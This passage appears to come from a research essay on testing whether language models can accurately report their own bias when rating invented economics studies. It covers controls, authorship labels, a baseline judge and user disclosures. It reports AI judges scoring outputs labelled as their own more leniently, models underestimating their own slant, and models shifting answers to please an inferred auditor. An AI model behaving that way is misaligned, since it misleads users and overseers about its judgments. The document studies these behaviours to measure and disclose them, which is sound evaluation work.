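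Researchers will need even more pairs if some are close copies of others. In one reading test, where several questions concern the same passage, Miller found that accounting for this overlap tripled the standard error. Suppose the 100 pairs are four variants each of 25 studies, and scores for variants of the same study are correlated at 0.3. The variance of the measured slant is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and Model A's interval widens to between +0.20 and +0.60.

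Asking the same question repeatedly is only a partial substitute for writing more questions. In Miller's worked example, asking every question four times halves the variance, but no amount of repetition reduces it by more than two-thirds. Researchers who test many models also need to allow for chance findings. Even if none of ten models had a blind spot, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would appear to. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for this across comparisons and handles related questions.

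### The controls

Assigning slants at random would show that Model B gives a stock answer. Researchers could fine-tune copies of Model B on slanted assessments of studies, tossing a coin to decide the direction of each copy's slant and never mentioning slant in the examples. They would then measure each copy's slant, because fine-tuning may not have the intended effect.

Suppose one copy has a slant of +0.50 and another −0.40. If both output 0.00, their average error is 0.45, and no other single answer used for both can do better because the two slants are 0.90 apart. Copies that answered +0.35 and −0.25 would have an average error of 0.15. With six copies, a single answer used for all of them would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the direction of all six slants. Success would still not prove that the model can describe slants it acquired in ordinary training.

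**Hidden authorship** shows whether a judge is more lenient because the assessments are identified as its own. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled the same story selections as either the judge's own or another language model's. On average, selections scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on the seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

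The slant test should therefore repeat step two without labels, and again with false labels. Suppose that without labels Model A's estimate of its own slant rises from +0.10 to +0.30, while its estimates for the others stay the same. Its error about itself falls to 0.10 and its blind spot disappears, so the label was responsible. If its estimate stayed at +0.10, a more likely explanation would be that Model A considers pro-intervention readings fair, whoever wrote them. Researchers could check this by asking it about another model with a similar slant.

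Removing the labels may not hide authorship completely. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to identify which of ten models wrote a text did little better than guessing. But *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the models it tested predicted the next word with more certainty in their own text than in other models' text, with a stronger effect in larger models. A judge might therefore react to its own style without being able to identify whose it is.

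Having models choose criticisms from a fixed list would remove differences in writing style. Chae and colleagues used prewritten story ingredients for the same reason, but simple software could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Researchers could also ask each judge to guess whether it wrote the assessments, then check whether its errors depend on the guess.

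Asking a model about its slant in different wordings shows whether its view is stable. The prompts should give no clue to the asker's politics, since *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that such clues change models' answers. Half the wordings should mention intervention first, and the other half should mention the market first. Researchers should report the range of estimates as well as the average. If Model C's estimates for itself ranged from −0.40 to +0.20, their average of −0.10 would be accurate only by luck.

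A comparison judge that always gives the average slant sets a minimum standard. If the average slant in a separate group of models is +0.10, this judge would be wrong by 0.30 about Model A, 0.00 about Model B and 0.30 about Model C. Model C's description of itself is more accurate than the judge's answer, Model A's is no more accurate, and Model B's is less accurate.

Such a standard may be hard for models to beat. Blandfort and Pawar predicted each model's behaviour in a given situation from the average behaviour of other models in the same situation. These predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's actual behaviour, higher than for any method that involved questioning models. The comparison judge here is cruder, since it gives one figure for every model.

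### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Copies with opposite slants describe themselves in the same way | The model is repeating a stock description |
| A model is less accurate about itself than about others, but only when it knows which assessments are its own | It has a blind spot like the one found in people |
| A model underestimates its own slant even with authorship hidden, and makes the same mistake about others with a similar slant | It considers that slant fair |
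| A model is accurate about itself and others after reading assessments, but not about itself without them | It infers slant from a record, as an outsider could |
| A model is accurate about itself without reading any assessments, even when its slant was randomly assigned, and an outside model trained on the same examples is less accurate | It may have privileged access to its slant |
| A model is no more accurate about itself than the comparison judge | Its self-report adds nothing to knowing how models lean on average |
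| A model's estimates change greatly with the wording | It has no stable self-description to test |
| A model makes large errors about every model | It can't recognise slant from these assessments, so its blind spot score means little |

Evidence of privileged access would be the hardest result to obtain, because the outside model must have had a fair chance to learn about the model it is judging. The outside model had that chance in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, but not in the one by Mayne and colleagues. Researchers should also check that the model being judged can tell a slanted set of ratings from a fair one, since it could predict its own ratings without this ability.

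### What to tell a reader

A typical disclaimer might say, "AI can make mistakes and may reflect biases in its training data." This is true of Models A, B and C alike, so it doesn't help a reader decide which of their claims to check. Readers may not think to check at all. Lee and colleagues point out that a user who reads that a higher minimum wage sustains employment will probably take this as a summary of the evidence, even if it comes from a slanted assumption. A more useful disclosure for Model A would be:

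> In November 2026, we tested this version of Model A on 100 pairs of invented macroeconomic studies. It was too generous to results favouring government intervention in 55 pairs and to results favouring the market in 15. When asked about this slant, the model greatly underestimated it. We did not test its estimates of the effects of real policies.

This gives the reader a reason to look again at studies with pro-market results that the model dismissed. It doesn't show how far to adjust an estimate of the multiplier, because a slant of +0.40 measures how often the model treated pairs unfairly. Working out that adjustment would require a separate test on questions with known answers. The disclosure should name the task because a leaning on one test may not carry over to another, as Barmettler found with questionnaires and referendums.

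The developer or the application should supply this text, because Model A's own account would be misleading.

An application could also check a particular answer. Christian and Mazor note that nobody can establish whether a single human decision was biased, because nobody can see what the person would have decided without the biasing information. With a language model, the application can change that information and ask a fresh copy. If Model A dismissed a study of regional spending, the note beside its answer might read:

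The model objected that 50 regions were too few to support this study's low multiplier. When we showed fresh copies of the model the same study with a high multiplier, they did not raise this objection and rated the methods 30 points higher. The model's starting belief justifies only 18 of those points.

The reader would then know which criticism to distrust and roughly how unfair the rating was. Ratings vary by chance, so the application should run each version several times before showing such a note.
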